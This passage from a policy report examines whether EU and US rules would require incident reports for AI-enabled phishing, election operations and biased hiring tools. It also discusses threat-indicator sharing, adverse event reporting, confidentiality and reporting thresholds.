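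An election operation fits the rules even less well. Fake newsrooms and invented voters do not injure anyone or shut down infrastructure, and a false story about a candidate does not necessarily break an EU law on fundamental rights. The AI Act does classify systems intended to influence voters as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, software like the platform that targeted Malaysia could fall under Article 73 if someone used it in Europe. But the duty to report would fall on the company that built the software to deceive people.

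A biased hiring tool has the best chance of being reported to a regulator, because unlawful discrimination in recruitment can breach a right that EU law protects. However, the duty to report probably does not apply before December 2027. After that, someone still has to discover the disparity and link it to the tool. If an employer never compares its selection rates for men and women, neither the employer nor the tool's supplier will have anything to report.

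| Case | Would the AI Act require a report today? | And after December 2027? | Under the American state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing campaign | Only, perhaps, after a grave breach | The same | Very unlikely |
| Election operation | Probably not | Possibly, but from the operator itself | Very unlikely |
| Biased hiring tool | Probably not | Yes, if someone finds unlawful discrimination | No |

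### What companies tell one another

Companies often warn one another about misuse even when no law requires it. They exchange threat indicators, which are technical details such as an email address, a web domain or the hash of a malicious file. A company that receives one can immediately search its own records for it. The email address that linked ChatGPT accounts to phishing messages was one such indicator, and hashes of known child abuse images work the same way.

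These exchanges can be much faster than a 15-day report, and they go to someone who can act. But a company chooses what to share and with whom, so a small email service or a local election office may hear nothing. Attackers can also replace an address or domain within hours. A shared list can spread mistakes, such as including an innocent person whose mailbox criminals had hijacked.

Unintended harms have no established equivalent. A skewed hiring model has no address to block, and its fault may appear only with certain settings or applicants. The closest substitute would be a test that others can repeat. An employer that found the six-point gap could send the supplier its matched pairs of invented applications, the results, and the model's version and settings. The supplier could pass these to its other customers, who could run the pairs through their own tools that week.

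Companies have less reason to share this kind of evidence. An attacker threatens all of them, whereas a company that describes its own biased tool may give rejected applicants grounds to sue. The EU's code of practice tries to reduce a similar fear by stating that a serious incident report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis notes. That may reassure a company dealing with the AI Office, but it might not protect an employer in court.

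Disclosing an unintended harm has helped uncover other incidents at least once. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own tests, where it found incidents that two of the victims had missed. The disclosure was useful in the same way as a threat indicator is to a security team, because it described a failure specific enough to search for.

### The dispute over wider reporting

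*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues for an adverse event reporting system, similar in principle to those that collect the side effects of medicines. Even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so governments need a way to learn about harms after a model's release. Existing authorities may already have the power to deal with many of these harms, and the reports would show where they do not.

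California's collision reports are good evidence that compulsory reporting can reveal what the news does not. There is also some evidence that publicity changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit that published the gaps in AI systems' error rates between groups, after which the providers narrowed those gaps.

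Companies' disclosures to investors are a poor substitute for incident reports. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had mentioned the type of risk behind each incident, either in filings before the incident or in the next one after it. In 62 of 64 disinformation and surveillance incidents, the company had done neither. For fraud and manipulation, the share was 42%. Companies have to tell investors about risks to their own finances, and a false story about a politician seldom costs the provider or platform money.

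Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The most common objection is that reporting burdens companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus mostly postponed this problem instead of fixing it. Raposo criticizes the Act's demands as a whole, and reporting may be one of the cheaper ones for a company that already monitors its system. But a small employer that rents a hiring tool might need outside help to tell drift from chance, and the supplier would be better placed to do that work for all its customers.

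Confidentiality is a more difficult problem because a useful report may contain private conversations, an unrepaired security flaw or details that attackers could use to work out how investigators found them. The European and Californian systems send reports to authorities and do not require anyone to publish them. This protects the details, but another employer with the same hiring tool learns nothing about the fault. An authority could publish a short description of each fault after the company has repaired it, or publish one without naming the company.

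Regulators could also receive too many reports to read. If each of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 had required an incident report, a regulator would have received more than 11 million from one company, and a campaign against a ministry would have been very hard to find among them. A very high threshold produces too few reports, as the American state laws show. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds to suit the policy's purpose and adjusting them as the technology changes.

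Hennis points out that the code of practice directs providers to take account of near misses when they reassess their risks, although the AI Act does not mention them. As a compromise, regulators could extend this idea by requiring individual reports of the gravest events and regular totals for everything else. A provider might state each quarter how many phishing operations it had stopped and how many accounts it had examined to find them.

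Regular totals would also help with hiring tools, because a duty that begins when a company becomes aware of harm gives it a reason not to look. If an employer instead had to submit how many men and women applied and how many of each the tool selected, it would have to calculate the selection rates whether or not it suspected a problem. The June rates would be 30% and 24%, and a regulator could compare them with January's without waiting for a complaint.
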